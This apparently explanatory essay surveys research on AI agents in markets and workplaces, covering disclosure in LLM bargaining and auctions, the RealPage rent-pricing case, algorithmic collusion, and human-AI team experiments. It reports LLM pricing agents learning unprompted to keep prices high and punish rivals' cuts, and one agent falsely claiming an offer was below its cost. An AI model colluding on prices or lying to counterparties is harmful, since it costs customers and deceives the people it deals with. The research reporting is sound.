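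The bargaining results are harder to interpret. With six messages, Grok 4.7's agents reached a deal every time when they had full information, up from 80% with coarse information, but the average score of those deals fell from 0.89 to 0.17. Disclosure increased total gains because no worthwhile deal failed, but most of the gains went to whichever side spoke first. Sellers took 98.7% of the gains when they opened and 17.4% when the buyer did. Longer talks made the division fairer for several other models. With full information, the average deal between Claude Opus 5.5 agents scored 0.24 with two messages and 0.92 with six. Two messages allow only one take-it-or-leave-it offer, which favours the opener. With six messages, seven of the ten models scored higher overall under full disclosure.

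### Why the auctions broke down

Full disclosure reduced gains in the auctions for nine of the ten models, all except Gemini 3.7 Flash. A smaller auction shows how this happens. Suppose two buyers value an item at 90 and 70, and two sellers can each supply one at costs of 30 and 45. The auction matches the highest bid with the lowest asking price, then the next highest with the next lowest. A pair trades at the midpoint of its two prices if the bid is at least as high as the asking price. If the buyers bid their true values and the sellers ask their true costs, both pairs trade, for gains of 60 and 25, or 85 in total.

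Now suppose that everyone can see all four figures and tries to profit from them. The buyers bid 50 and 40, and the sellers ask for 65 and 80. The highest bid is below the lowest asking price, so nobody trades. The auction has still matched buyers and sellers who could gain 85 together, so candidate quality is 100%, realised performance is zero, and the gap is 100%. Much the same happened in the experiment, where candidate quality stayed above 99% for every model. With full information, sellers running on all ten models set their asking prices further above their costs, and buyers running on nine of the ten bid further below their values. The losses were largest where even the least valuable of the worthwhile trades had a wide margin between the buyer's value and the seller's cost.

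The failures come partly from greed and partly from the difficulty of agreeing on a price without talking. In the example, any single price between 45 and 70 would let both pairs trade if everyone named it, and nobody could then gain by naming a different one. But each agent must guess which price the others have in mind, and buyers have a reason to go lower and sellers to go higher. A published reference price might therefore prevent many of the failures. A second round might too, by letting traders revise prices that nobody accepted, as many real exchanges do.

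The sizes of these effects probably won't carry over to real markets. The trading instructions told agents to calculate the other side's gain whenever they knew its exact values, and not to accept an offer merely because it was profitable. This is sensible advice for a hard bargainer, but it also encouraged the behaviour the researchers were measuring. The researchers also chose markets with particular features, ran the models at a low reasoning setting, and did not measure how much a model's answers vary when it faces the same market again. However, the auction result also held when models faced different models instead of copies of themselves. Erdogan and colleagues paired four of the models with one another, and full disclosure lowered auction gains in all six pairings, by 4.9 to 14.6 percentage points.

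### Coarse signals and mediators

Revealing less is the simplest remedy. With two goods, knowing which one the other agent prefers is enough to find a good swap, so exact figures mostly help an agent claim a larger share. With ten goods, there are far more possible swaps, and full disclosure raised realised gains for nine of the ten models. GPT-5.1's gains rose from 63.8% to 80.4%. In bargaining, full disclosure also helped all six mixed pairs when the total gain was 15 or less, where few prices suit both sides. A market designer should therefore reveal more when good deals are harder to find.

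Who gets the information also matters. In a smaller set of auctions with four models, sellers got a smaller share of the gains when only buyers received exact figures, and a larger share when only sellers did. Data pooled among sellers alone, such as the rents that competing landlords share through pricing software, could similarly increase sellers' share.

Conversation can partly replace disclosure. When Erdogan and colleagues extended trading talks from two messages to twelve, GPT-5.1's gains rose by 30.6 percentage points with the least information but by only 2.8 with full information. But agents can also lie. In one negotiation, a Claude Sonnet 5 seller with a cost of 22.4 told a GPT-5.1 buyer that an offer of 25 was below its cost. The buyer raised its offer to 26, which was 0.6 below its limit. The seller repeated the false claim, refused the offer and missed a profit of 3.6. Myerson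 and Satterthwaite analysed this kind of failure.

A mediator could use exact values without passing them on. In another test with four models, a third copy of the model acted as mediator and proposed a swap to maximise total gains, which the two traders could only accept or reject. With full information, the mediator came close to the maximum. Agents that negotiated directly in the same markets did better with coarse information than with full information. When information was less than full, direct negotiation beat mediation because the traders could learn about each other as they talked.

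This is promising, but the researchers gave the mediator the true values. A real mediator would often have to ask for them, and a buyer who expects the mediator to split the gains has a reason to report a low value. Myerson and Satterthwaite's proof covers mediators that rely on such reports, so a more capable AI mediator could not overcome this problem by designing a better procedure. It would need a way to check what the parties tell it, such as access to a supplier's accounts. The parties would also have to trust it with those accounts, and trust that it was not working for its own profit, as the broker was.

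### Proving how an agent sets its price

An agent could also keep its owner's figures private while proving that it follows a particular rule. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (Xie, 2026) models a seller whose agent sets each buyer's price from an estimate of what the item is worth to them. It cites a field experiment in which personalised prices raised a firm's expected profit by 19% over the best single price and cut consumers' total gain by 23%, although more than 60% of consumers got a lower price.

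Suppose the seller promises to leave the buyer a fifth of the item's value, and the buyer tells its own agent to insist on a fifth. These rules seem compatible. But if the seller's agent estimates the value at 100, it asks for 80, and if the buyer's agent estimates it at 90, it will pay at most 72. In general, let the seller promise a share *η* (eta) of its estimate *m*ˢ, and let the buyer require a share *σ* (sigma) of its estimate *m*ᴮ. They can trade only if

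(1 − *η*)*m*ˢ ≤ (1 − *σ*)*m*ᴮ.

The buyer in this deal needs evidence about the item's value, such as the data behind the estimate of 100. Proof that the seller kept its pricing promise would not save the deal, because the seller did keep it. That proof would help if the buyer suspected that the seller's real estimate was 85, since the promised price would then have been 68. Neither shows what the item is truly worth, or that a fifth is a fair share.

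Proof of the rule protects buyers from a broken promise. Evidence about the seller's estimate can hurt buyers, because it may persuade them to accept a higher price without creating any new gain. Xie concludes that sellers may provide too little proof when buyers get much of the benefit, and too much when proof mainly helps sellers charge more. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, a standard for purchases by AI agents, already uses signed records of what a buyer authorised. Those records can help settle whether an agent had permission to buy, but not whether the price was fair.

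Proof might also make both sides less defensive. In one of Xie's numerical examples, without proof the seller keeps its freedom to charge high prices and the buyer sets a strict limit. With proof, the seller commits to restraint, the buyer relaxes the limit, and the seller's payoff rises by about 29% before the cost of providing the proof. The example shows only that this outcome is possible. Xie sets the buyer's cost of being strict at 0.223, for an item worth either 1 or 3. By the example's figures, proof would change the buyer's policy only if that cost were between about 0.220 and 0.228. At lower costs, the buyer would stay strict even with proof, and at higher costs, it would not be strict even without proof.

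Reputation may restrain sellers when proof is unavailable. In Xie's repeated version of the model, a seller who makes an excessive offer loses future business even if the buyer rejects it, provided the buyer can tell who made it. Some evidence for this comes from another field experiment that Xie cites, in which human customers who had recently paid more for an item and then saw it deeply discounted ordered 14.8% less over the next 28 months. A seller whose agents can return under a new name has much less to lose, so persistent identities for AI agents may be as useful as proofs.

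### How an unused model can change the rules

Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, argue that how AI agents interact is a design choice. Disclosure rules are part of that choice, and they may need revision whenever a new model appears. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets*, found that a new model can change which rules are best and who gains from them, even if nobody uses the model.

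Shapira and colleagues analyze a setting in which two people, Alice and Bob, each choose a language model to act for them. A regulator chooses the rules, including what each side knows about the other, whether they may exchange messages, and how long talks can last. In one bargaining example, four models are available and the regulator wants the fairest outcome. The best rules give Alice 0.49 and Bob 0.50, with a fairness score of 1.00. A fifth model then becomes available to both. Under the existing rules, Alice would use it and fairness would fall to 0.976, so the regulator switches to rules that score 0.990. Neither side then uses the fifth model, but Alice gets 0.52 and Bob 0.46, a slightly lower total. Alice gains from the threat that she would use the model, which the paper calls the "poisoned apple" effect.

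To find out how often this might happen, Shapira and colleagues took results from 80,100 simulated games among 13 models. They calculated what would change when each model was added to every possible set of the others, which gave more than 50,000 additions for each type of game and regulatory goal. Many additions helped one side and hurt the other. In up to about three in ten of those cases, the regulator had changed the rules and neither side used the new model.

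Allowing the regulator to ban models can make this worse. When it could also ban one model, the rate rose from 25.0% to 40.6% in bargaining with a fairness goal, and it rose in every other combination of game and goal. Releasing a new model can change both the best rules and the best model to ban, which need not be the new one. The rate eventually fell as the regulator was allowed to ban more models, because fewer threats remained.

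These rates probably overstate the danger. The simulated regulator knows the outcome of every option and rewrites the rules for even a tiny improvement. In the example, switching raised fairness by only 0.014. The estimated payoffs are also imprecise. The 80,100 games were spread over 28 sets of rules and every pairing of 13 models, which leaves about 17 games per estimate, so noise may have caused some of the regulator's switches. A regulator who acted only on larger differences would be harder to manipulate, but would also leave some outdated rules in place. The models, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, are long out of date, and current ones could produce higher or lower rates. Nobody has observed the effect in a real market, where it would be hard to detect because transaction records don't show what would have happened without the new model.

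## Rent-setting software and prices that rise together

In the auction experiments, sellers got a larger share of the gains when only they could see exact figures. American landlords had a similar advantage over tenants. For years, competing landlords sent private lease records to RealPage, a Texas software company whose programs pooled the records to recommend rents to each landlord. The fullest account is a complaint by the federal government and ten states, the Department of Justice's *United States of America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (2025). Its contents are allegations, though many rest on RealPage's own documents and its customers' testimony. National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit* (2025) reports that RealPage denies wrongdoing.

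### From private leases to a recommended rent

Landlords who used RealPage's two main programs, YieldStar and its successor AI Revenue Management, sent the company new data every night. The data covered the rent on each signed lease after discounts, the length of the lease, and how many people had visited or applied. Competitors could find advertised rents online, but not these figures, and landlords do not advertise renewal rents. The two programs priced about 3 million homes. RealPage had data on more than 16 million, because it also collected records through its other products, such as software for managing leases.

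According to the complaint, AI Revenue Management produced a rent in five steps:

1. RealPage trained models of supply and demand on millions of leases and applications from many landlords. It then applied largely the same trained models to every customer in the country.
2. For each floor plan, such as a building's one-bedroom flats, the software picked similar buildings nearby. It used their signed leases to estimate the lowest and highest rents in the market.
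3. It forecast vacancies and applications, and checked whether the building was signing leases as fast as expected.
4. If leasing was off target or competitors' rents had moved, it recommended a new rent. It used competitors' leases to estimate how many tenants the landlord would lose at each price.
5. Once a manager had set the rent for the floor plan, the software adjusted it for each flat and lease length. It charged more for leases that would end when many others did, and any landlord could let it count competitors' expiring leases too.

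The fourth step was especially valuable to landlords, because a landlord who doesn't know what tenants are paying next door has to raise rents cautiously. RealPage told one customer that its estimates could justify a $50 increase on a day when the landlord might otherwise have chosen $10. The fifth step used competitors' data even if the manager had rejected the recommended rent.

RealPage also built in rules called guardrails that could override the models. The software never recommended a rent below its estimate of the market minimum, but it could go above the maximum. When a building reached its target occupancy, the software recommended the highest rent that competitors charged. When it predicted that a building would miss its target, a rule called revenue protection lowered the target instead of cutting the rent enough to fill the building.

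Suppose a landlord could fill ten empty flats at $1,500 a month, for $15,000 in total, or seven at $2,200, for $15,400. Leaving three empty earns the landlord $400 more a month, but three households that would each have paid at least $1,500 go without a flat. Competition usually discourages this because a tenant asked to pay $2,200 can go next door, but that tenant may find nothing cheaper there if the building sets its rents the same way.

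### Why landlords followed the recommendations

Managers could accept all the day's recommendations at once, but had to write a business reason for each one they rejected. RealPage's pricing advisers reviewed those reasons and took disagreements to the manager's boss. Landlords could also set the software to accept recommendations automatically, with a default limit of a 3% change a day or 8% a week. RealPage trained its advisers to suggest that reluctant landlords switch this feature on with a limit of 0%, so that the advisers would later only have to argue for a higher limit.

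Between January 2017 and June 2023, landlords' final rents for new leases were within 1% of the software's recommendation 40 to 50% of the time, and within 5% more than 85% of the time. The second figure is weaker evidence of the software's influence than it seems, because rents usually change little from one day to the next. A manager who ignored the software would probably still have set rents within 5% of its recommendation quite often.

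### Cooperation among landlords

Landlords supplied their data knowing that competitors would benefit, and in return got advice based on their competitors' data. One RealPage executive said that if enough landlords used the software, they would "likely move in unison versus against each other." RealPage also hosted meetings for its users. At one in May 2021, representatives of fifteen landlords used the chat to share their plans for raising renewal rents, and one asked, "Are we deciding as a group to remove hesitation? :)"

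This cooperation was partly centralised. Landlords kept the right to choose their rents, but RealPage chose the models and the guardrails, and landlords could not switch revenue protection off. The cooperation also depended on tenants knowing much less. Tenants saw a price but could not know which competitors' leases had shaped it. RealPage told landlords not to show tenants the full table of prices by move-in date and lease length, which could have revealed a cheaper option.

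Rents could rise together without the landlords promising one another anything. If rents go up at two buildings, the estimated market range for a third moves up, and the software may recommend an increase there too. That increase then feeds into the estimates for the first two. The process can also start with an ordinary rise in demand, so its effect on rents is hard to measure.

### How much did rents rise?

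Calder-Wang and Kim, in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, matched landlords' adoption of pricing software with rents and occupancy in their buildings from 2005 to 2019. Adopters raised rents more in booms and lowered them more in downturns than other landlords in the same market. This supports the main defence of such software, that it responds better to demand. A landlord who cuts rents promptly in a downturn fills flats that would otherwise stay empty, which also benefits tenants.

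The two economists then tested whether adopters were competing with one another. They estimated how readily tenants switch between buildings, then calculated the rents adopters would charge if they acted independently and if they also cared about each other's profits. The rents predicted under coordination fitted the data better. They estimated that coordination cost tenants about $25 a month in each of 4.2 million homes, or roughly $1.3 billion a year.

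The White House Council of Economic Advisers estimated a larger cost, about $70 a month per home and $3.8 billion in total in 2023, in *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024). It combined a model of competition with figures for how widely landlords in each area used the software. Calder-Wang and Kim's estimate is stronger evidence that landlords coordinated, because they tested that explanation against a rival one. The Council's figure mostly shows how large the harm would be if its model were right. Both estimates depend on assumptions about what rents would have been without the software.

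Calder-Wang and Kim's finding about downturns and the complaint's claim that the software resists cuts can both be true, because they rest on different comparisons. The economists compared adopters with other landlords, while the government compared the software's recommendations with what its own models would have recommended without the guardrails. The software could have cut rents faster than a typical manager and still have cut them too little. The study also ended before AI Revenue Management was in wide use.

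### Settlements without a finding of liability

The government alleged that landlords had illegally agreed with RealPage to share private data and align their prices. It also alleged that RealPage had monopolised the market for such software, of which it held about 80%. None of these claims against RealPage reached a federal trial. The company settled without paying the government damages or admitting wrongdoing, according to Fortune (2025). *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit* (Dixon, 2026) reports that a federal judge in North Carolina approved the settlement in May 2026.

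The Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) explains that the settlement sets different rules for running the software and training it. To recommend a rent, RealPage may generally use only public data and the property owner's own private data. It may train models on other landlords' private data if those data are at least 12 months old and don't come from active leases, but it can use private rents only in a model that predicts whether tenants will renew. Existing models may distinguish between states but not smaller areas, and future models may not distinguish between places within the country.

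RealPage must also let prices go below the market range as easily as above it, let each landlord choose the limits for automatic acceptance, and stop rewarding landlords for following recommendations. A monitor will check compliance for three years, and the government can inspect the code. The settlement lasts seven years, though the government can end it after four.

These rules should make it harder to respond to a competitor's private discount, because a year-old lease is weak evidence of what that competitor charges today. They do less to stop many landlords from using the same pricing method. In *Closing Costs*, a critique for the American Antitrust Institute, Fisher (2026) accepts the settlement's goals but asks how its terms would prevent shared pricing rules. Two competing landlords can still run the same models on the same public listings and react in much the same way when the market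 changes.

Tenants brought a separate class action in Tennessee against RealPage and dozens of landlords. Strupp (2026) reports in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* that the court approved settlements worth nearly $360 million in October 2026. That is less than a tenth of the harm that the Council of Economic Advisers estimated for 2023 alone, and equals about three and a half months of the harm estimated by Calder-Wang and Kim. The comparison is rough because the class and the studies may not cover the same homes. A settlement also reflects each side's chance of losing, so a low figure could mean that the harm was small or hard to prove.

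Several states are still pursuing their own claims. RealPage argued that its federal settlement left nothing to decide in those claims, and the states asked the court to reject that argument, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*. Nine states have settled with the landlord LivCor for $7 million, according to MLex's *LivCor deal with states approved by US judge in RealPage litigation* (2026). A judge has cancelled the 29 March 2027 date for the District of Columbia's jury trial against RealPage and several landlords, according to Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*. The settlements do not establish whether anyone broke the law.

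Courts have been less receptive to claims based only on competitors' use of the same software. In *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025), a federal appeals court rejected a claim against Las Vegas hotels that licensed the same pricing program. The customers who sued did not allege that the program pooled the hotels' confidential data.

Some states have passed laws instead of waiting for the courts. In 2025, New York restricted rent-setting software that collects and analyses data from two or more landlords, whether current or historical, so its law goes further than the federal settlement. Connecticut also restricted such software that year. A California law in force since January 2026 covers every industry. It prohibits using a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or coercing others into adopting the algorithm's recommended prices. It also makes such cases easier to start,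 because plaintiffs' initial complaints no longer have to include facts that tend to rule out the possibility that the defendants acted independently.

### Algorithms that learn to punish price cuts

Prices can also rise together without pooled data or a shared vendor. Calvano and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, showed this with two simulated sellers that each used Q-learning, a simple method of learning by trial and error. The algorithms could not send messages, and neither was programmed to cooperate.

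In every round, each algorithm chose one of 15 prices after seeing the two prices from the round before. There are 225 possible pairs of previous prices, so each algorithm kept a table of 225 × 15 = 3,375 estimates. Each estimate, *Q*, was the long-run profit it expected from charging a certain price after a certain pair. After every round, the algorithm updated the estimate it had just used:

new *Q* = (1 − *α*) × old *Q* + *α* × (profit + *δ* × best next *Q*).

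Here *α* (alpha) sets how quickly the algorithm learns, and *δ* is again the weight on the next round. Suppose *α* is 0.15, *δ* is 0.95 and the old estimate is 5. If the algorithm earns 0.3 and the highest estimate for the new pair of prices is 5.2, the new estimate is 0.85 × 5 + 0.15 × (0.3 + 4.94), or about 5.04. A price can therefore have a high estimate even if it earns little immediately, because it can lead to profitable later rounds. The algorithms tried many random prices at first, then increasingly chose the price with the highest estimate.

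Each item cost 1 to supply. Competing sellers would have charged about 1.47 and earned 0.223 each per round, while a cartel would have charged about 1.92 and earned 0.338. In the main simulation, the algorithms eventually earned about 85% of the extra profit available to a cartel, or roughly 0.320 each per round.

High prices alone don't prove collusion, since the algorithms might not have learned that undercutting is profitable. To check, Calvano and colleagues forced one algorithm to cut its price for a single round. The other cut its own price in the next round, and over several more rounds both returned to roughly their old prices. This punishment made the original cut unprofitable in nearly all cases. The strategy follows the repeated-game logic from the first section, except that the algorithms learned it themselves and resumed cooperating after the punishment. Collusion weakened with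 more competitors, and the algorithms earned 64% of the extra profit with three sellers and 56% with four.

Learning took about 850,000 rounds on average in the main simulation, or more than 2,300 years at one price a day. A company could train its algorithm in a simulated market first, but its real competitors might behave differently. Uncertain demand seems to be a smaller obstacle. In *Algorithmic Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, Calvano and colleagues (2021) tested the algorithms in a market like Green and Porter's. The algorithms still learned to collude, with price wars after low prices.

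Some high prices in such simulations come from poor learning. In *Collusion by Mistake*, Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov found that algorithms can settle on high prices because they stop exploring too soon. Customers pay too much whatever the cause, but the cause matters for policy because better algorithms might avoid this mistake and would probably also be better at punishing rivals that cut prices.

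### German petrol stations

The best-known evidence from a real market comes from *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad and colleagues, 2024), a study of German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. The researchers had detailed price records but no list of which stations had bought the software. They counted a station as an adopter if it suddenly showed at least two of three changes at about the same time: changing prices more often, making changes of a different size, and reacting faster to competitors.

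Stations that choose to buy software may differ from others in ways that also affect their profits. For instance, a station expecting less competition might invest more. To reduce this problem, the researchers used adoption across the rest of a station's brand to predict whether that station adopted the software, since a head office's decision should depend less on conditions at any one station.

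In their 2020 working paper, adoption raised margins, the gap between a station's price and its wholesale cost, by about 9% on average, but only at stations with competitors nearby. In places with exactly two stations, margins didn't change when only one adopted and rose by 28% when both did. The increase began about a year after both had adopted, which is consistent with the algorithms needing time to learn.

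Better forecasts of demand do not easily explain this pattern, since they should also have helped stations with no competitors. It is less clear that the algorithms learned to collude on their own. The researchers could not inspect the programs, and two stations might have bought software from the same supplier, which would make the case more like RealPage's. The researchers also had to infer which stations had adopted the software, and some of those inferences were probably wrong.

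### Language models as price-setters

Language models can set prices without a long training period. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes this as the main reason for a new round of experiments, since earlier algorithms learned slowly and competitors could exploit them. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had two copies of GPT-4, a 2023 model, set prices in a market much like Calvano's. Each copy saw past prices, sales and profits, and wrote notes to itself for later rounds. The copies could not talk to each other, and their instructions included nothing about collusion.

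Within 300 rounds, prices settled above the competitive level, by an amount that depended on wording a manager might think harmless. Both sets of instructions told the model to maximise long-run profit, but one added that charging less than a competitor usually increases sales. Without that addition, prices were higher and the models' notes mentioned the danger of a price war more often. When the researchers inserted concerns about a price war into the notes, the models charged more.

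Sellers can also avoid competition by dividing a market. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which language models ran firms that sold several products. The firms came to specialise in different products without communicating, so each faced less competition.

These experiments mostly gave every seller the same model, whereas real competitors use different models, instructions and data. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found that differences in patience and in access to data weakened collusion. A difference in model size did not, because one model came to lead and the other to follow. Deliberately varying the software might therefore protect customers, but varying only the size of the models would not be enough.

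Differences in patience can make a workable cartel harder to find without making it impossible. Suppose two sellers share a cartel profit of 40 a round. Either can take all 40 once by undercutting the other, but a price war then leaves both with nothing. A seller that values the next round's profit at *δ* times the current round's will cooperate only if its share is at least 1 − *δ*. If one seller's *δ* is 0.9 and the other's is 0.4, they need shares of at least 10% and 60%. An equal split fails because the impatient seller would undercut, but a split of 35% and 65% would work. Models that negotiate well might find such a split more easily if they could communicate.

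### Separating collusion from common costs

Two petrol stations that both raise their prices by ten cents may have colluded, or may both be paying ten cents more for fuel. The studies above suggest several ways to tell the difference.

| Test | If sellers act independently | If they collude |
|---|---|---|
| Compare prices with costs and demand | Changes in costs and demand explain the higher prices | Margins rise more than costs and demand explain |
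| One of two competitors adopts the software | The adopter may gain from better forecasts | Margins rise mainly once both adopt |
| A seller with no competitors adopts it | It may gain from better forecasts | Coordination adds nothing |
| One seller briefly cuts its price | A competitor responds only as far as its own immediate profit justifies | A competitor cuts further for a while, then both return to high prices |

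No single test can detect every way that pricing software raises prices. Brown and MacKay (2023), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, studied online sellers of allergy drugs and found that prices can rise even when sellers don't give up profit to punish each other. If one seller's software quickly matches any price cut, its competitor gains little by cutting and may keep its price high. In their model, this raised average prices by about 5% compared with sellers who set prices at the same time and equally often, leaving customers worse off.

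Investigators can test software more directly than they can test human managers. They could run a program twice under the same market conditions, once with a competitor's price cut and once without, and see whether it responds in a way that costs its owner money now but discourages future cuts. They could also remove competitors' private data and measure how far the recommended price falls. The government's right to inspect RealPage's code could make such tests possible for that company's software. To test a language model, investigators would need the exact model, instructions and notes, and would have to repeat the test many times because the answers vary.

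Even clear evidence that companies punish each other's price cuts might not be enough to win a case. American antitrust law generally requires an agreement, so competitors who keep prices high just by watching and responding to one another usually break no law. The landlords' contracts with RealPage and their exchanges of private data gave prosecutors something to call an agreement. Two companies whose separate algorithms learn to punish price cuts may leave no such evidence, even if their customers lose just as much.

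## People and AI deciding together inside organisations

AI should have more room to increase total gains inside an organisation than in a market, because colleagues share at least some goals, while buyers and sellers want different prices. But colleagues also compete for promotion, and managers judge the people whose help they need. An AI system that improves a company's decisions can also change who gets the credit and whose job the company still needs.

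### The Procter & Gamble experiment

At Procter & Gamble, a consumer goods company, new products usually start with a small team from research and development (R&D) and the commercial side. In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could do some of what a teammate does. Between May and July 2024, 791 employees each spent a day in an online workshop, working on real problems from their own business units, such as baby care or grooming. The company promised to show the best proposals to the heads of those units, so participants had a reason to try.

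The researchers assigned people at random to four groups:

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 154 people | 155 people |
| Working in pairs | 115 pairs | 126 pairs |

Each pair had one R&D specialist and one commercial specialist. The AI was a chat tool built on GPT-4, and everyone given access to it received an hour of training first. Experts in business and technology then scored each proposal from 1 to 10 without knowing who had written it or whether they had used AI.

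Pairs without AI scored 0.24 standard deviations higher than people who worked alone without it, individuals with AI scored 0.37 higher, and pairs with AI scored 0.39 higher. One person with AI did about as well as two people without it. If scores follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.37 means that a typical person with AI did better than about 64% of those who worked alone without it.

There is strong evidence that AI helped individuals, but not that it helped pairs. Pairs with AI scored 0.15 higher than pairs without it, a difference that could easily be chance (*p* = 0.24). The true effect on pairs could be as large as the effect on individuals, or zero. Dell'Acqua and colleagues suggest that about 60% of the benefit to individuals came from AI replacing what a human teammate would have contributed. This is a rough guess, because it treats the uncertain 0.15 as the part of the benefit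 unrelated to teamwork.

AI also narrowed the divide between specialisms. When working alone without AI, R&D staff leaned towards technical proposals and commercial staff towards commercial ones, but with AI the two groups' proposals were about equally technical. With AI, employees who rarely worked on new products did about as well alone as pairs without AI that included someone more experienced. A narrower divide could prevent some misunderstandings between departments, but it might also reduce the variety of ideas. *Adaptive Complementarity in Human–AI Systems* (Heydari, 2026) cites an experiment in which AI suggestions improved writers' stories but made them more alike.

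People with AI were worse at choosing among their own ideas. Each individual or pair wrote five ideas and picked one to develop. Pairs without AI picked their best idea about 50% of the time, compared with about 37% for individuals and pairs with AI. Picking at random would succeed 20% of the time. The AI groups still did better overall because their ideas were better to begin with. Dell'Acqua and colleagues suggest that the AI's approving replies may have weakened people's judgement, or that people understood ideas less well when they had not fully worked them out themselves.

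Proposals by individuals with AI were also longer, at nearly 900 words against about 380, and their length might have impressed the judges. But among people without AI, longer proposals did not score higher, and AI had already improved the five initial ideas. It is less clear how far the results apply to established teams, because most partners barely knew each other and worked together for only one day. Procter & Gamble gave money to Harvard Business School's AI institute and had earlier paid one of the researchers as a consultant, but random assignment and blind scoring make it unlikely that these ties affected the main result.

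### When a pair beats both of its members

The experiment had no group in which GPT-4 worked alone, so it can't show how much the people added. In many proposals, AI wrote more than three-quarters of the sentences. A person and an AI system achieve complementarity when they do better together than either does alone. This is stricter than augmentation, which only requires the person to do better with AI than without it.

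*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment in which AI helped people judge whether hotel reviews were fake, but the AI was more accurate alone. People working alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people who saw the AI's answer 69%. In the same experiment, people and the AI together classified photographs of birds more accurately than either did alone.

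The table adds a calculation of how often only the person or only the AI was right. The calculation assumes that each case has two possible answers and that the person's mistakes are unrelated to the AI's.

| Out of 100 cases | Hotel reviews | Bird photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone is right | 55 | 81 |
| AI alone is right | 73 | 73 |
| Person with AI is right | 69 | 90 |
| Only the AI is right (calculated) | 33 | 14 |
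| Only the person is right (calculated) | 15 | 22 |
| Maximum, if the person always picks the right answer when the two disagree (calculated) | 88 | 95 |

With the hotel reviews, people who followed the AI in a random seven out of nine disagreements would get 69 right, the same as in the experiment, without any skill at telling good advice from bad. With the birds, people who followed the AI at random would never get more than 81 right. To reach 90, they had to pick the right answer in 31 of the 36 disagreements.

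In general, let *b* be the number of cases in which only the AI is right and *c* the number in which only the person is right. Suppose the person wrongly rejects a share *r* of the AI's good answers in the first group, and keeps their own answer in a share *k* of the second. The pair beats the AI only if

*kc* > *rb*.

A more accurate AI makes this harder. If the AI is right 95% of the time and the person 80%, then on the same assumptions *b* is 19 and *c* is only 4. A person who corrects two of those four AI mistakes can overrule only one of the 19 correct answers and still do better than the AI alone.

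### Meta-analyses and newer models

Vaccaro and colleagues combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They used Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two averages measured in standard deviations and corrected for small samples. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone (*g* = −0.23). The pair usually beat both when the person was better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but usually did worse than the AI when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54).

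The type of task mattered too. Pairs did worse than their better member in decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options (*g* = −0.27). They seemed to do better than both members in creative tasks, such as writing text or making images (*g* = 0.19). The 34 results for creative tasks were too few to rule out an effect of zero, but the difference between the two types was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work is easier to divide, with the person supplying the main idea and the AI the routine detail. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then made the final choice.

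Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In October 2026, the same researchers published *AutoAnalysis*, a meta-analysis of 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI, which produces text or images. Again, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (*g* = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 results, because few experiments tested the AI alone, and it shrinks to −0.20 without the outliers. Pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked a sample of only 30 papers at each stage. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers, so many of its experiments probably used models that are now old.

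Other recent research suggests that complementarity is hard to achieve. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5-mini with more than 420 people on difficult questions. The AI got 68.9% right, and a majority vote of the people got 49.9% right. Choosing between the two answers based on how confident each side was gave 69.3%. In medicine, *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combined the results of earlier studies and found that clinicians with AI did not always do better than AI alone.

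Conversation may produce better results than one-way advice. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, analysed the answers of 667 people to multiple-choice questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning. People alone got 55.5% right, and GPT-4o, a model from 2024, got 71%. People who could talk with GPT-4o improved by an estimated 24 percentage points and did better than the AI alone. They improved even on questions that the AI alone could not solve. Riedl and Weidmann then analysed other experiments in which people could read the AI's advice but not reply to it. On every question the AI got wrong, people with advice did worse than people without it. But the two sets of experiments used different tasks and AI systems, so conversation may not explain the whole difference.

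### Over-reliance, under-reliance and knowing when to defer

Over-reliance means following AI when it is wrong. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) summarises experiments by Shaw and Nave in which 1,372 people could consult an AI assistant on reasoning problems. Accurate advice improved their answers, and faulty advice led to worse answers than people gave without AI. Consulting the AI also made people more confident, even when it led them to a wrong answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that people with AI advice were less willing to admit that they didn't know, even though the advice was usually wrong and the experiment rewarded accuracy. This is a particular problem in organisations, where admitting doubt often prompts someone to ask a colleague.

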